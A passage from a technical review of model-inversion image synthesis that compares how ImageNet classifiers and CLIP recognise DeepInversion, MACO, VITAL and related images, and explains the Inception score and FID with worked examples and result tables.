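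The scores are also relevant to VGG-11. MobileNet and VGG16 score lowest on images from the two transformers, and they are also the weakest of the six designs on photographs, at roughly 70%. All six are convolutional and so differ from a transformer to a similar degree, which suggests that a classifier's strength does matter when architectural distance varies little. The pattern does not hold for images from ResNetV2, on which VGG16 reaches 90% while EfficientNet, a considerably better classifier, scores lowest at 82%. A VGG can therefore recognise images from a ResNet quite well, at least when the images come from MACO.

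Another result from the same paper supports the distinction between class evidence and realism. When Fel and colleagues removed the cropping and noise from MACO while making images from FlexiViT, FlexiViT's score for the intended class rose from 5.05 to 11.7. But the images' distance from photographs of that class, computed from the network's internal features, rose from 618 to 707. The score came from the source network itself, so it does not show that transfer accuracy would change in the same way.

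There is also some doubt about whether the MACO figures can be reproduced. When Görgün and colleagues ran MACO on a ResNet-50 at 224 by 224 pixels, the source network recognised only 29.43% of the images. When the source was a ViT-L-16, a larger transformer, it recognised 44.33%. They observed that MACO often seemed to produce irrelevant features that led the source network to predict unrelated classes. Images that fail so often on their own source seem unlikely to reach 90% on six other networks. Fel and colleagues used larger images (512 by 512 pixels) and other trained networks, which may explain the difference. Görgün and colleagues were also promoting a competing method. In any case, a MACO transfer score applies only to the set-up in which it was measured.

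The comparison of MACO with the older methods in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reprints the 2023 scores, so it should not count as a replication.

### A later test with cropped images

Researchers have since used DeepInversion's feature-statistics loss for dataset condensation, which replaces a large training set with a much smaller synthetic one. *Squeeze, Recover and Relabel* (2023) introduced one such method, SRe2L, which combines a classification loss with the stored batch-normalization statistics. It drops the two smoothness penalties, which contributed little to the accuracy of networks trained on the images. At each step, it selects a random crop, enlarges it to full size and updates only that region.

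Because of these crops, the images contain many small regions with features of the class, such as several volcano tops or shark bodies, spread over the whole picture. The method's inventors consider this an advantage, since networks trained on the images will also receive them as crops.

*Dataset Distillation via Curriculum Data Synthesis in Large Data Era* modified the procedure. Its method, CDA, starts with large crops and gradually allows smaller ones, so that the picture's layout can form before its details. The paper reports how often PyTorch's MobileNet-V2 recognises SRe2L images, CDA images and real training photographs. The photographs provide a baseline that the original DeepInversion test lacked.

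| What MobileNet-V2 classified | SRe2L images | CDA images | Training photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 79.34% | 81.25% | 82.16% |
| Random crops, average of ten | 87.48% | 82.44% | 72.73% |

Whole images from the synthetic sets do slightly worse than photographs, so the advantage that DeepInversion images had has disappeared, even though the evaluating network has the same design. However, these images were made differently from those of Yin and colleagues. The main experiments with SRe2L and CDA inverted a ResNet-18 instead of a ResNet-50 and used at most 4,000 updates instead of 20,000. They also worked on crops, so the features in a finished picture may be smaller than those in MobileNet-V2's usual inputs.

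Cropping a photograph lowers accuracy by 9.4 points, as expected, because the crop may miss the object or cut it in half, but cropping an SRe2L image raises accuracy by 8.1 points. Nearly any part of an SRe2L image is enough to identify the class, and a part is often better than the whole. This is consistent with an image filled with repeated class features, and it is direct evidence that class information is distributed differently in these images than in photographs.

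Accuracy on CDA images changes by only 1.2 points. The paper concludes that CDA images closely resemble real ones in prediction accuracy. This is true of the whole images, though similar accuracy doesn't mean the images themselves are similar. On crops, accuracy is still almost ten points higher on CDA images than on photographs.

DeepInversion shifts and flips its images but does not optimise enlarged crops, so its images may contain less repetition. Nobody appears to have run the crop comparison on them. It would show how much of their high transfer accuracy comes from repeated features, and it needs only the finished images, some photographs and an evaluating network.

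### Transformers and recent networks as judges

We know of no test from 2025 or 2026 in which an ImageNet-trained transformer or modern convolutional network classified images made by matching batch-normalization statistics. The recent papers on dataset condensation instead train a new network on the synthetic images and test it on photographs. *Rectified Decoupled Dataset Distillation* (2025) does this with two transformers, ViT-B-16 and Swin-V2-T. *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* (2025) also tests how useful synthetic images are for training networks that were not used to make them, but its method does not match batch-normalization statistics.

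How well a network learns from synthetic images does not show whether an already trained network would recognise them. A transformer trained on a small synthetic set may do badly because it needs more examples, even if an already trained transformer would recognise every image. *Squeeze, Recover and Relabel* gives this need for more data as the explanation for the poor results of its own small transformer. Images that a trained network recognises easily may also be too similar to one another to teach a new network much.

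A trained ViT or ConvNeXt could easily fill this gap by classifying existing DeepInversion images, with no change to the method. The photographs that ResNet-50 classifies correctly would be a suitable baseline. The reverse test is also possible, because *Squeeze, Recover and Relabel* built a small transformer with batch normalization and used it as a source network. The images recovered from it have so far been used only to train other networks.

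Görgün and colleagues tested one transformer on DeepInversion images. The transformer, which is part of CLIP and was not trained on ImageNet's labels, recognised these images much less often than it recognised photographs.

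## Recognition by CLIP, a network trained on different data

Görgün and colleagues made DeepInversion images from a ResNet-50 and classified them with CLIP, which assigned the intended class to 29.9% of them and the right class to 69.1% of comparable photographs. The four ImageNet networks that Yin and colleagues used had recognised between 80% and 94% of an earlier set of DeepInversion images. The two teams used different images and different evaluating networks, so either could explain why CLIP recognised a smaller share of the DeepInversion images.

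### How CLIP chooses among ImageNet's classes

CLIP combines an image network and a text network. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, and the cosine of the angle between two lists measures how well an image and a text match. Training used batches of 32,768 image-text pairs, raising each image's match with its own text and lowering its match with the other 32,767 texts. According to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the image network did not start from ImageNet weights, so it inherited no features from an ImageNet classifier.

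The class descriptions are sentences, such as "a photo of a volcano", because a class name alone can be ambiguous. ImageNet has one "crane" class for the bird and another for the machine, and the word alone does not distinguish them. Sentences give the text network some context, and averaging 80 different sentences per class raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by 3.5 points over a single sentence.

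CLIP's training data are separate from ImageNet but related to it. CLIP's developers searched the web for images whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, which covered the entries of WordNet, the dictionary from which ImageNet takes its classes. CLIP has therefore probably learned from captions that mention nearly every ImageNet class. Its training data may also include some of the test photographs. The developers looked for duplicates in 35 test collections and found that the duplicates raised accuracy by at most 0.6 points, so duplicates probably do little to inflate CLIP's score on photographs.

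### The test and its results

Görgün and colleagues generated three images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, each from a different random seed. The resulting 3,000 images per method and source network are enough to keep the margin of sampling error below 2 points. They evaluated the images with CLIP ViT-B/32, a transformer with patches of 32 by 32 pixels, using 80 sentences per class.

The metrics are top-1 accuracy and top-5 accuracy, which counts an image as correct if the intended class is among CLIP's five best matches. Random guessing would score 0.1% and 0.5%. The real-image baseline consists of ImageNet photographs that the source network classified correctly.

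| Source network | Images | Recognised by source network | CLIP top-1 | CLIP top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Photographs | 100% (by selection) | 69.11% | 92.23% |
| ResNet-50 | DeepInversion, batches of 64 | 100% | 29.90% | 55.20% |
| ResNet-50 | DeepInversion, batches of 1 | 100% | 4.73% | 12.63% |
| ResNet-50 | DeepInversion, multi-resolution, batches of 64 | 50.47% | 17.20% | 40.43% |
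| DenseNet-121 | Photographs | 100% (by selection) | 70.64% | 93.16% |
| DenseNet-121 | DeepInversion, batches of 64 | 100% | 10.00% | 25.47% |
| DenseNet-121 | DeepInversion, multi-resolution, batches of 64 | 31.30% | 7.23% | 20.03% |

All of these scores are far above chance, so even the worst set contains some class evidence that CLIP can use. But CLIP recognises the ResNet-50 images less than half as often as photographs, and the DenseNet-121 images about a seventh as often. CLIP's ratio of correct to incorrect answers is about a fifth as high on the ResNet-50 images as on photographs. For VGG-11, the weakest of the four ImageNet networks on DeepInversion images, that ratio was nearly twice as high on the ResNet-50 images as on photographs.

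When CLIP misclassifies an image, the right class is also less likely to be among its five best matches if the image came from DeepInversion. The right class is in the top five for 75% of misclassified photographs from the ResNet-50 baseline, compared with 36% of misclassified DeepInversion images made from ResNet-50 and 17% of those made from DenseNet-121.

The low DenseNet-121 score may be partly due to loss weights that were not tuned for that network. Görgün and colleagues list one set of DeepInversion loss weights, adapted from Yin and colleagues' published code, and do not mention adjusting it for DenseNet-121. The feature-statistics loss sums one pair of terms per normalization layer, and DenseNet-121 has 121 such layers, while ResNet-50 has 53. The same weight therefore probably gives this loss more influence, relative to the classification loss, on DenseNet-121 than on ResNet-50.

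### One image at a time or sixty-four together

Reducing the batch from 64 images to one lowers CLIP's recognition rate from 29.90% to 4.73%. This fits the earlier argument that a batch of one should do badly. ResNet-50 itself recognises 100% of the images in both cases.

A batch of 64 may still be too small. Suppose a channel responds only to keyboards, which appear in five of the 1,000 classes. If the program draws each image's class at random, 73% of batches of 64 will contain none of those five classes. To match the stored mean, the program would still have to produce a keyboard response at about 0.5% of positions. In ResNet-50's last feature maps, which are 7 by 7, that is about 16 of the batch's 3,136 positions, all of them in images of other things. A batch of 1,216, the size Yin and colleagues used, would lack all five classes only 0.2% of the time.

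CLIP might therefore recognise more images from larger batches, but two batch sizes are not enough to estimate how many more. The improvement from a batch size of 1 to 64 could continue up to 1,216, or it could have levelled off by 64.

### Methods that do without stored statistics

Görgün and colleagues also tested methods that do not use batch-normalization statistics and so work on a wider range of source networks. The table gives CLIP's top-1 accuracy. DeepInversion has no entry for the last three networks, which lack the statistics it needs. The last row shows VITAL, the team's method, which uses photographs.

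| Images | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | ConvNeXt | ViT-L-16 | ViT-L-32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 69.11% | 70.64% | 65.66% | 64.78% | 65.83% |
| DeepInversion | 29.90% | 10.00% | – | – | – |
| MACO | 12.87% | 9.33% | 7.20% | 3.93% | 17.53% |
| Fourier | 6.73% | 4.87% | 2.77% | 1.67% | 10.30% |
| VITAL | 66.62% | 58.70% | 63.53% | 68.17% | 55.97% |

On ResNet-50, CLIP recognises DeepInversion images more than twice as often as MACO images. On DenseNet-121, the recognition rates for the two methods differ by less than a percentage point, which is within sampling error. Plug-In Inversion, the method of Ghiasi and colleagues, reaches 11.00% on DenseNet-121. It minimises only the classification loss, with no penalty terms, while enlarging the image in stages and shifting its colours at random.

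DenseNet-121 recognises only 9.20% of its MACO images, so the optimisation largely failed, and CLIP recognises about the same share. DenseNet-121 recognises all of its DeepInversion images, but CLIP's score on them is similar to its score on the MACO images.

The stored statistics therefore seem to help CLIP recognise images from one source network but not the other. The comparison is indirect because these methods differ from DeepInversion in more than the feature-statistics loss. DeepDream differs from DeepInversion only in that loss, but it was not tested.

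### What fifty photographs per class add

VITAL's images come much closer to the baseline. CLIP recognises 66.62% of those made from ResNet-50, and its top-5 accuracy on them, 92.56%, matches its top-5 accuracy on photographs. But VITAL requires 50 training photographs of the intended class, so it cannot replace DeepInversion when no photographs are available.

VITAL runs the reference photographs through the source network and sorts each channel's values by size. It then adjusts the synthetic image until its sorted values match the average of the photographs'. This fits the whole distribution of values instead of only the mean and variance. VITAL uses no classification loss because the reference photographs already determine the class.

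With five photographs per class instead of 50, CLIP still recognises 57.60% of the ResNet-50 images, nearly twice its score for DeepInversion. With 100 per class it recognises 65.67%, so the benefit has levelled off by then.

Görgün and colleagues also mixed photographs of other classes into the reference set. Adding five reduced CLIP's accuracy from 66.62% to 61.03%, and adding 20 reduced it to 47.30%. When they chose the references without regard to class, the images lost coherence, although the paper gives no score for that case.

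DeepInversion's stored statistics mix all the classes in the same way. The contamination results therefore suggest that much of the information CLIP needs is about the features of the particular class, which the stored averages do not contain. The results do not prove this, because DeepInversion has a classification loss to compensate for the mixing and VITAL does not.

### Class names and unusual images

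CLIP's labels are sentences instead of categories learned from examples, so ambiguous class names might cause some of its errors. They can explain only errors that also occur on photographs, because CLIP used the same sentences for the photographs and recognised 69% of them. Confusion between similar names should also leave the right class among CLIP's top five guesses, but for 45% of the ResNet-50 images it is not among them.

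CLIP's results on other unusual images suggest that it handles strange-looking pictures better than an ImageNet network does. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* compared it with ImageNet classifiers on seven datasets of images unlike the usual photographs, including sketches and artistic renditions. A ResNet-101 made five times as many mistakes on these as on ordinary ImageNet photographs. CLIP reduced the gap in accuracy between the two kinds of picture by up to 75%.

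However, people make sketches and renditions for other people, so CLIP's success on them does not guarantee success on images from an optimiser. VITAL's images are a closer comparison because, like DeepInversion's, they start from noise and are optimised through ResNet-50. The VITAL paper acknowledges that they are not photorealistic, lose local detail and sometimes resemble Manet's paintings. CLIP recognises them almost as often as photographs, so CLIP does not fail on synthetic images in general.

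CLIP's training varied its images only by taking random square crops after resizing, and its developers suspect that this lack of variation in scale partly explains its weaker results on low-resolution pictures. ImageNet classifiers usually train on crops of many sizes, all enlarged to fill the frame. If DeepInversion images show parts of objects at unusual sizes, ImageNet networks may have an advantage over CLIP that is unrelated to which features they use.

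### Whether the second set of images was worse

The DeepInversion images that CLIP classified may be poorer than Yin and colleagues' originals. They were made in batches 19 times smaller, and batch size has a large effect when batches are small. Görgün and colleagues also list a weight of 1 under the symbol λ without naming the loss it applies to. If it applies to the feature-statistics loss, it is 100 times the weight Yin and colleagues used.

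The length of the optimisation is also uncertain. Görgün and colleagues give no number of updates, only a running time of one to three minutes. If that is the time per image, the optimisation could have been as long as the original full run, which took about 47 seconds of GPU time per image. If it is the time for a batch of 64, each image took less than three seconds.

ResNet-50 recognises only half of the multi-resolution images made from it, so these images are clearly defective. The learning rate is a possible cause. Görgün and colleagues give a single value for DeepInversion, 0.05, whereas Yin and colleagues used 0.2 for this variant, which has only 3,000 updates. Smaller steps with so few updates could leave many images unfinished. But Yin and colleagues don't report how often the source network recognised their multi-resolution images, so the variant may have had this problem from the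 start.

The 29.90% figure comes from the full-size run, which passed the source network's test. Passing rules out a complete failure of the optimisation, but the images could still be poor, since batches of one also passed. Better settings would have to more than double CLIP's recognition rate to match its baseline on photographs. The increase from batches of one to batches of 64 was larger than that, so weaker images could in principle account for most of the shortfall.

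### Features that ImageNet networks have in common

The ImageNet networks may instead respond to features that CLIP does not use, such as the bars in the earlier zebra example. CLIP was trained to match each image with one of 32,768 texts, which could include descriptions of wallpaper, barcodes and striped shirts, so relying on bars alone would often have led to mistakes.

An experiment by CLIP's developers suggests that ImageNet contains patterns of limited use on other datasets. They kept CLIP's image features and fitted a new classifier to ImageNet's training photographs. Accuracy rose by 9.2 points on ImageNet but fell by 4.7 points on renditions and 2.8 points on sketches. The developers could not say confidently whether the gain came from spurious correlations.

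Other inversion methods show a similar gap between evaluating networks. Ghiasi and colleagues used Plug-In Inversion to make one image per class from a ViT B-32 and classified the images with a wide range of pre-trained convolutional networks, transformers and multi-layer perceptrons. Mean accuracy was 77.0% top-1 and 89.5% top-5. When Görgün and colleagues applied the published code to the larger ViT-L-32, CLIP's accuracy on the images was 38.47% top-1 and 67.40% top-5. The source network recognised all of them, so the optimisation had reached its target. The two source networks differ but are closely related, so the comparison is reasonable evidence that CLIP recognises fewer inverted images than most ImageNet networks do.

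MACO is a less useful parallel because the ResNet-50 itself failed to recognise most of the images generated from it. CLIP scored 12.87% on these images, far below the transfer scores that Fel and colleagues reported.

CLIP's low scores may come partly from its architecture, not only from its training data. The CLIP in this test is a transformer, while the source network and all four evaluating networks in the original DeepInversion test are convolutional. Across the five source networks in the table above, CLIP scores highest on both MACO and Fourier images when they come from ViT-L-32, and lowest on both when they come from ViT-L-16. ViT-L-32 uses 32-pixel patches, as CLIP ViT-B/32 does, while ViT-L-16 is a transformer of similar size with 16-pixel patches. Sharing a patch size may help, or larger patches may produce coarser patterns that any network recognises more easily.

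### Both kinds of evaluating network on one set of images

The simplest way to separate these explanations is to classify the same images, such as the 3,000 that Görgün and colleagues made from ResNet-50, with both CLIP and the four original ImageNet networks. If the ImageNet networks again recognised 80% to 94%, these images would be about as good as the originals by the original measure, and the gap would have to come from the evaluating networks. If the ImageNet networks recognised only 30% or 40%, the images would be weaker than the originals, and CLIP's low score would be weak evidence about ImageNet-specific features. Running CLIP on the original images would complete the comparison.

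Further networks could separate the effect of training data from that of architecture. CLIP's developers trained five ResNets as well as three transformers, so all four combinations are possible:

| Training | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs and labels | ResNet-18, VGG-11 | ViT-B/32 |
| Web images and text | CLIP ResNet-50 | CLIP ViT-B/32 |

Each network would need its own baseline on photographs. If both versions of CLIP did badly and both kinds of ImageNet network did well, the training would be responsible. If both transformers did badly, the architecture would be the more likely cause.

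The classifier that CLIP's developers fitted to ImageNet photographs could be another check, because it keeps CLIP's image features but replaces the sentences with learned categories. If its accuracy on DeepInversion images, relative to photographs, were much higher than ordinary CLIP's, the sentences would be part of the problem. If it did no better, the features that ResNet-50 uses would probably be missing from CLIP's image network or too weak there to decide the class.

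A shared set would also let researchers compare the two networks image by image. If ResNet-18 recognised 94.4% of the set and CLIP recognised 29.9%, at least 64.5% of the images would be recognised by ResNet-18 but not by CLIP. People could then judge whether those images show the object, some of its parts or only its texture.

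## Inception score and FID compared with real images

Researchers often use two scores to compare synthetic images with photographs. The Inception score (IS) is high when an Inception network classifies each image confidently and the whole set covers many classes. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is the distance between the feature means and covariances of two image sets, so a lower value means the sets are closer. DeepInversion images have an IS of 60.6, compared with 331.9 for ImageNet's training photographs. Yin and colleagues did not report an FID. In later work, DeepInversion's rank depends on which network supplies the features.

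### How the Inception score works

An Inception network trained on ImageNet gives each image x a probability for every class y, written p(y|x). The average of these probabilities over the whole set is p(y). *Comparison and Analysis of Image-to-Image Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021), a survey, gives the formula

IS = exp( E_x [ D_KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) ] )

E_x is the average over all images. D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for one image is the sum over classes of p(y|x) · log( p(y|x) / p(y) ). The divergence is zero when the image's probabilities equal the set's average and grows as they differ more from that average.

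Suppose there are four classes with equally many images of each, and the network gives every image a probability of 0.97 for the right class and 0.01 for each of the others. Each class then has an average probability of 0.25. The divergence is the same for every image:

0.97 × log(0.97 / 0.25) + 3 × 0.01 × log(0.01 / 0.25) = 1.3152 − 0.0966 = 1.2186

The score is the exponential of 1.2186, which is 3.38. With complete certainty, it would be 4, the number of classes. It would fall to 1 if the network gave every class a probability of 0.25 for every image. It would also be 1 if all the images showed the same class, however clearly, because each image's probabilities would then equal the average.

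The logarithm of the score is the entropy of p(y) minus the average entropy of p(y|x), where entropy measures how widely the probability is spread. *Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) describes the usual interpretation, in which high entropy of p(y) indicates variety and low average entropy of p(y|x) indicates good individual images.

### A recognition test under another name

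The IS depends only on the output of an ImageNet classifier, so it also tests whether another network recognises the images. Inception-V3 recognised far more DeepInversion than DeepDream images in the transfer test, so a higher IS for DeepInversion largely repeats that result and is not independent evidence. The scoring network was also trained on ImageNet, so it may share non-natural features with the source network.

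Transfer accuracy counts a correct label the same at 40% confidence as at 99%, whereas higher confidence raises the Inception score. The Inception score also doesn't depend on the intended class. If the network confidently labelled every volcano "geyser" and every geyser "volcano", the score would stay the same.

The Inception score does not compare generated images with real photographs. *An Introduction to Image Synthesis with Generative Adversarial Nets* (2018) points out that a generator can get a perfect score by repeating one perfect image per class. *A Note on the Inception Score* (2018) gives a simpler example, in which each "image" is a single number and a classifier separates low numbers from high ones. A generator gets the maximum score of 2 by outputting minus infinity and plus infinity equally often.

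If the probability of the high class is 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), a generator that outputs −1 and 1 equally often has an Inception score of 1.12, and one that outputs −5 and 5 equally often has a score of 1.92. If the real data lie around −1 and 1, the score rises as the outputs move outward from the data. An inversion method can similarly produce images that score higher but are further from real ones, because it searches for inputs that raise a class probability.

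### DeepInversion's score next to photographs and GANs

Yin and colleagues compared their images with those from several generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains a generator to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, cannot distinguish from photographs. Unlike DeepInversion, a GAN needs the training photographs. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) gives scores for real photographs and for images from another classifier-based method.

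| Images | Size in pixels | IS | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet training photographs | not given | 331.9 | Santurkar and colleagues |
| Images from a robust classifier | 224 | 259.0 | Santurkar and colleagues |
| BigGAN | 256 | 233.1 | Santurkar and colleagues |
| BigGAN-deep | 256 | 202.6 | Yin and colleagues |
| BigGAN | 256 | 178.0 | Yin and colleagues |
| DeepInversion | 224 | 60.6 | Yin and colleagues |
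| SAGAN | 128 | 52.5 | Yin and colleagues |
| SNGAN | 128 | 35.3 | Yin and colleagues |
| WGAN-GP | 128 | 11.6 | Yin and colleagues |
| DeepDream | 224 | 6.2 | Yin and colleagues |

DeepInversion scores almost ten times as high as DeepDream, a difference too large for details of the measurement to explain. Its lead over SAGAN is much less certain because the images differ in size. Santurkar and colleagues note that BigGAN scores 233.1 at 256 pixels but only 166.5 at 128, a fall of 29%. If DeepInversion's score fell by the same percentage at 128 pixels, it would be about 43, below SAGAN's. This is only a rough estimate, since each BigGAN score comes from a generator trained for that size.

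BigGAN's two scores at 256 pixels probably differ because the two papers quote results for different values of truncation, a setting that gives up some variety in exchange for cleaner images. Software adds further uncertainty. *A Note on the Inception Score* reports that the most commonly used code contains several errors and relies on an unusual version of the network with 1,008 classes instead of 1,000. The comparison with photographs combines scores from two teams that may have used different code, but code alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 60.6 and 331.9.

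### Why the score is low when recognition is high

Inception-V3 classifies DeepInversion images correctly more often than validation photographs, yet their IS is less than a fifth of the score for training photographs. Low confidence could explain this. Suppose a set of images covers all 1,000 classes evenly, and the network gives each image's correct class a probability c and spreads the rest evenly over the other 999. A set with c = 89% has an IS of about 331, close to the training photographs' score, and one with c = 68% has an IS of about 59, close to DeepInversion's. Both sets would have a transfer accuracy of 100%, because the correct class always has the highest probability.

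Poor coverage is another possible cause, since images from only 61 classes, all classified with complete certainty, would score 61. A set's score also can never exceed the number of images in it. Commonly used code divides the images into ten groups and averages the groups' scores. Yin and colleagues do not say how many images they used, but if they ran that code on one batch of 1,216 images, no group could have scored above 122.

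A later experiment makes low confidence the more likely cause. In *IMAGINE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) tested a modified DeepInversion that also uses a target photograph for each image. They synthesised 5,000 images from targets in all 1,000 classes, so poor coverage of the intended classes cannot explain the IS, which was still only 68.5. The modified method may behave differently from the original, but its score is close to the original's.

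This result does not fit easily with the idea that DeepInversion images exaggerate the evidence for their class. If they only exaggerated it, an Inception network should be more confident on them than on photographs. The images may combine strong class features with odd textures that lead the network to assign a little probability to many other classes, which would lower the IS even if the top label stayed correct. Inception's probabilities on the images would show whether this happens, but the published results contain only the summary scores.

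### A high Inception score from a robust classifier

Santurkar and colleagues provide a clear case in which images with a better IS were not closer to photographs. They used a robust ResNet-50, a classifier trained on photographs slightly altered to make them as hard as possible for it to classify. To make an image, they drew a random starting picture from a Gaussian distribution fitted to the photographs of one class. They then raised the score for that class over 60 steps while keeping the picture within a fixed distance of its starting point.

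On ImageNet, the images from Santurkar and colleagues had a better IS than BigGAN's (259.0 against 233.1) but a much worse FID (36.0 against 7.4). The researchers' explanation is that their samples are essentially adversarial examples, meaning inputs optimised to make a classifier give a particular answer. Such inputs often work on other classifiers too, so they probably also produce the confident predictions that the IS measures. A GAN, by contrast, is trained to make images indistinguishable from photographs, which should help its FID.

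Santurkar and colleagues describe the images as diverse and realistic, and they argue that changes in a robust classifier's predictions correspond to visible features. Part of the high IS may therefore come from clear but exaggerated class features. The advantage in IS did not extend to CIFAR-10, where their images scored 7.5, compared with 9.22 for BigGAN's images and 11.2 for real photographs.

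This case shows that optimising images for one ImageNet classifier can raise their IS without making them correspondingly closer to photographs, so DeepInversion's small lead over SAGAN is weak evidence that its images are more realistic. The case does not prove that DeepInversion's score is inflated, because DeepInversion uses an ordinary classifier and has a much lower IS.

### How FID compares two sets of images

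FID does use photographs. A network processes both sets of images, and each image yields a list of feature values, usually taken from the layer just before the class scores. The standard version uses an Inception network and 2,048 features. Each set then has a mean vector μ, with one entry per feature, and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. FID treats both sets as Gaussian distributions and computes the Fréchet distance between them, as *An Introduction to Image Synthesis with Generative Adversarial Nets* explains:

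FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ )

Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where σ is the standard deviation. For example, if a "fur" feature has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3 on photographs, but 0.7 and 0.2 on synthetic images, the FID is 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05.

A set of synthetic images can have a poor FID because the images look wrong or because they are too alike. Suppose the photographs' fur values have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. If every synthetic image had a fur value of exactly 0.5, the means would match, but the lack of variety would still give an FID of 0.3² = 0.09. Two sets with the same means and covariances have an FID of zero, even if they differ in other ways.

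### Why the source network's own features favour DeepInversion

If FID uses the source network's features, it measures something close to what DeepInversion's feature-statistics loss has already optimised, since both compare feature means and variances. A low FID on these features shows that the optimisation worked, but it is poor evidence that other networks would respond to the images as they do to photographs.

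FID and the loss overlap only partly. FID averages each feature over an image's positions and then measures how these averages vary between images, whereas the loss pools positions and images together. FID also uses the covariances between features, which the loss ignores. Suppose a fur feature and an eye feature each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8 on photographs but zero on synthetic images. If the means agree, the loss for these features is zero, but the FID is 0.42. Own-feature FID can therefore still detect some failures, such as fur without eyes.

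Other work also suggests that inverted images suit their source network best. *MixMix* reports an experiment on quantization, which stores a network's weights at lower numerical precision and uses images to limit the loss of accuracy. MobileNetV2 did about 4% better with images inverted from itself than with images inverted from ResNet-50, and ResNet-50 also did better with its own images. The experiment tested how useful the images were rather than how they looked, but the result is consistent with an advantage in the source network's own features.

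Yin and colleagues' closest equivalent to an FID is a plot of synthetic images and training photographs of the class "hand-held computer" along the two main directions of variation in ResNet-50's final features. Competition with the student widened the region that the synthetic images covered. But the plot has the same weakness, because ResNet-50 was also the source network. It doesn't show whether the two sets would overlap as much in another network's features.

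### DenseNet-121 images in two feature spaces

Görgün and colleagues computed two FIDs for most of the images in their comparison, one with the source network's features and one with ResNet-50's. The images made from DenseNet-121 allow a direct comparison of the two FIDs. The table orders the methods by the FID computed with the source network's features.

| Method | FID in DenseNet-121's features | Rank | FID in ResNet-50's features | Rank |
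|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInversion, batches of 64 | 0.20 | 1 | 93.26 | 2 |
| VITAL | 0.27 | 2 | 79.40 | 1 |
| DeepInversion, multi-resolution | 0.83 | 3 | 186.16 | 3 |
| Plug-In Inversion | 1.23 | 4 | 377.92 | 4 |
| Fourier | 1.63 | 5 | 409.89 | 5 |
| MACO | 1.80 | 6 | 418.60 | 6 |

DeepInversion has a lower FID than VITAL in DenseNet-121's features but a higher one in ResNet-50's. The other four ranks are the same in both columns. Only the ranks can be compared between columns, because FID depends on the scale of the features. Multiplying every feature by ten would multiply the FID by 100 for the same images.

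DenseNet-121's structure makes its DeepInversion images especially likely to score well when the same network supplies the features. Between its last batch-normalization layer and its final features, the network only sets negative values to zero and averages over positions. The loss therefore acts directly on the values from which the network computes these features.

We would expect this reversal from the circularity, but it does not prove that the circularity is the cause. VITAL also matches features of the source network, so it should have an advantage in that network's features too. Ranks can also reverse between methods that do not match the source network's feature statistics, such as MACO and Fourier. When the source is ConvNeXt, MACO has a lower FID than Fourier in ResNet-50's features (369.64 against 453.91) but a higher one in ConvNeXt's own features (62.55 against 59.60). The same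 reversal occurs for ViT-L-32.

VITAL may do worse in the source network's features partly because its images vary too little. It adjusts every image of a class towards the average of the same kind of reference photographs. Görgün and colleagues plotted images of five dog breeds in ResNet-50's final features and found that VITAL's images were in the centre of each breed's cluster. Real photographs are spread around that centre, and a set of images without that spread gets a worse FID.

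ResNet-50 is also of limited use for evaluating DenseNet-121's images, since both are convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. CLIP separated the two leading methods much more clearly, recognising nearly six times as many VITAL images as DeepInversion images. An FID computed from CLIP's image features would be more independent of the source network, and would have required little extra work because Görgün and colleagues had already computed those features to classify the images.

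### ResNet-50 images and batch size

For images generated from ResNet-50, Görgün and colleagues report FID only in ResNet-50's own features. DeepInversion scores 35.76 and VITAL 58.79, so DeepInversion appears closer to photographs. Yet CLIP recognised less than half as many of the DeepInversion images as of the VITAL images. In the plot of dog breeds, the DeepInversion images also fell in the correct clusters, although Görgün and colleagues found it hard to see a dog in them. They had an interest in VITAL's success, but CLIP's result supports their judgement. An FID for these images in DenseNet-121's features would show whether DeepInversion loses its lead in another network's features, as it did in the reverse case.

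Own-feature FID is still useful for comparing one method under different settings. For example, DeepInversion's FID rises from 35.76 with batches of 64 to 123.77 with batches of one.

The idealised dog channel from the earlier discussion of batch size helps explain the rise. Its average response has a variance of 0.106 between photographs. With batches of one, every synthetic image must have the same average response to match the stored mean, so the variance between synthetic images is zero and this channel alone adds 0.106 to the FID.

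### A mismatch between the text and the table

Readers of the VITAL paper could easily mistake its own-feature FID values for independent ones, because the main text describes FID as using ResNet-50's final features for all architectures. For the four other source networks, however, the main table gives the own-feature values, as a comparison with the longer appendix table shows. For VITAL images made from ConvNeXt, for instance, the main table gives 3.92, while the FID in ResNet-50's features is 88.63.

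This difference affects Görgün and colleagues' claim that VITAL's scores are more than an order of magnitude better than those of other methods. When FID is computed in each model's own features, the claim holds against MACO for ConvNeXt and ViT-L-32, where MACO's FID is about 16 times VITAL's. In ResNet-50's features, VITAL still has the lower FID for both models, but MACO's is only 4.2 times as high for ConvNeXt and 1.6 times as high for ViT-L-32.

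### An Inception-based FID for a modified DeepInversion

Wang and colleagues report standard FID for a modified version of DeepInversion. For each image, this version matches the feature means and standard deviations of one target photograph at four layers of ResNet-50, and it keeps the original loss based on the whole training set. Their own method, IMAGINE, also matches the target photograph, but it doesn't use the stored training statistics and adds a discriminator that compares small patches of the synthetic image with patches of the photograph. DGP, a competing method, adjusts a trained BigGAN to reproduce the target.

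The paper's supplement, *Image Synthesis by Image-Guided Model Inversion* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021), adds results for simpler versions of IMAGINE.

| Method | IS | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Basic inversion, no feature matching | 6.0 | 175.8 |
| DeepInversion with a target photograph | 68.5 | 65.9 |
| Matching the target photograph only | 99.1 | 55.4 |
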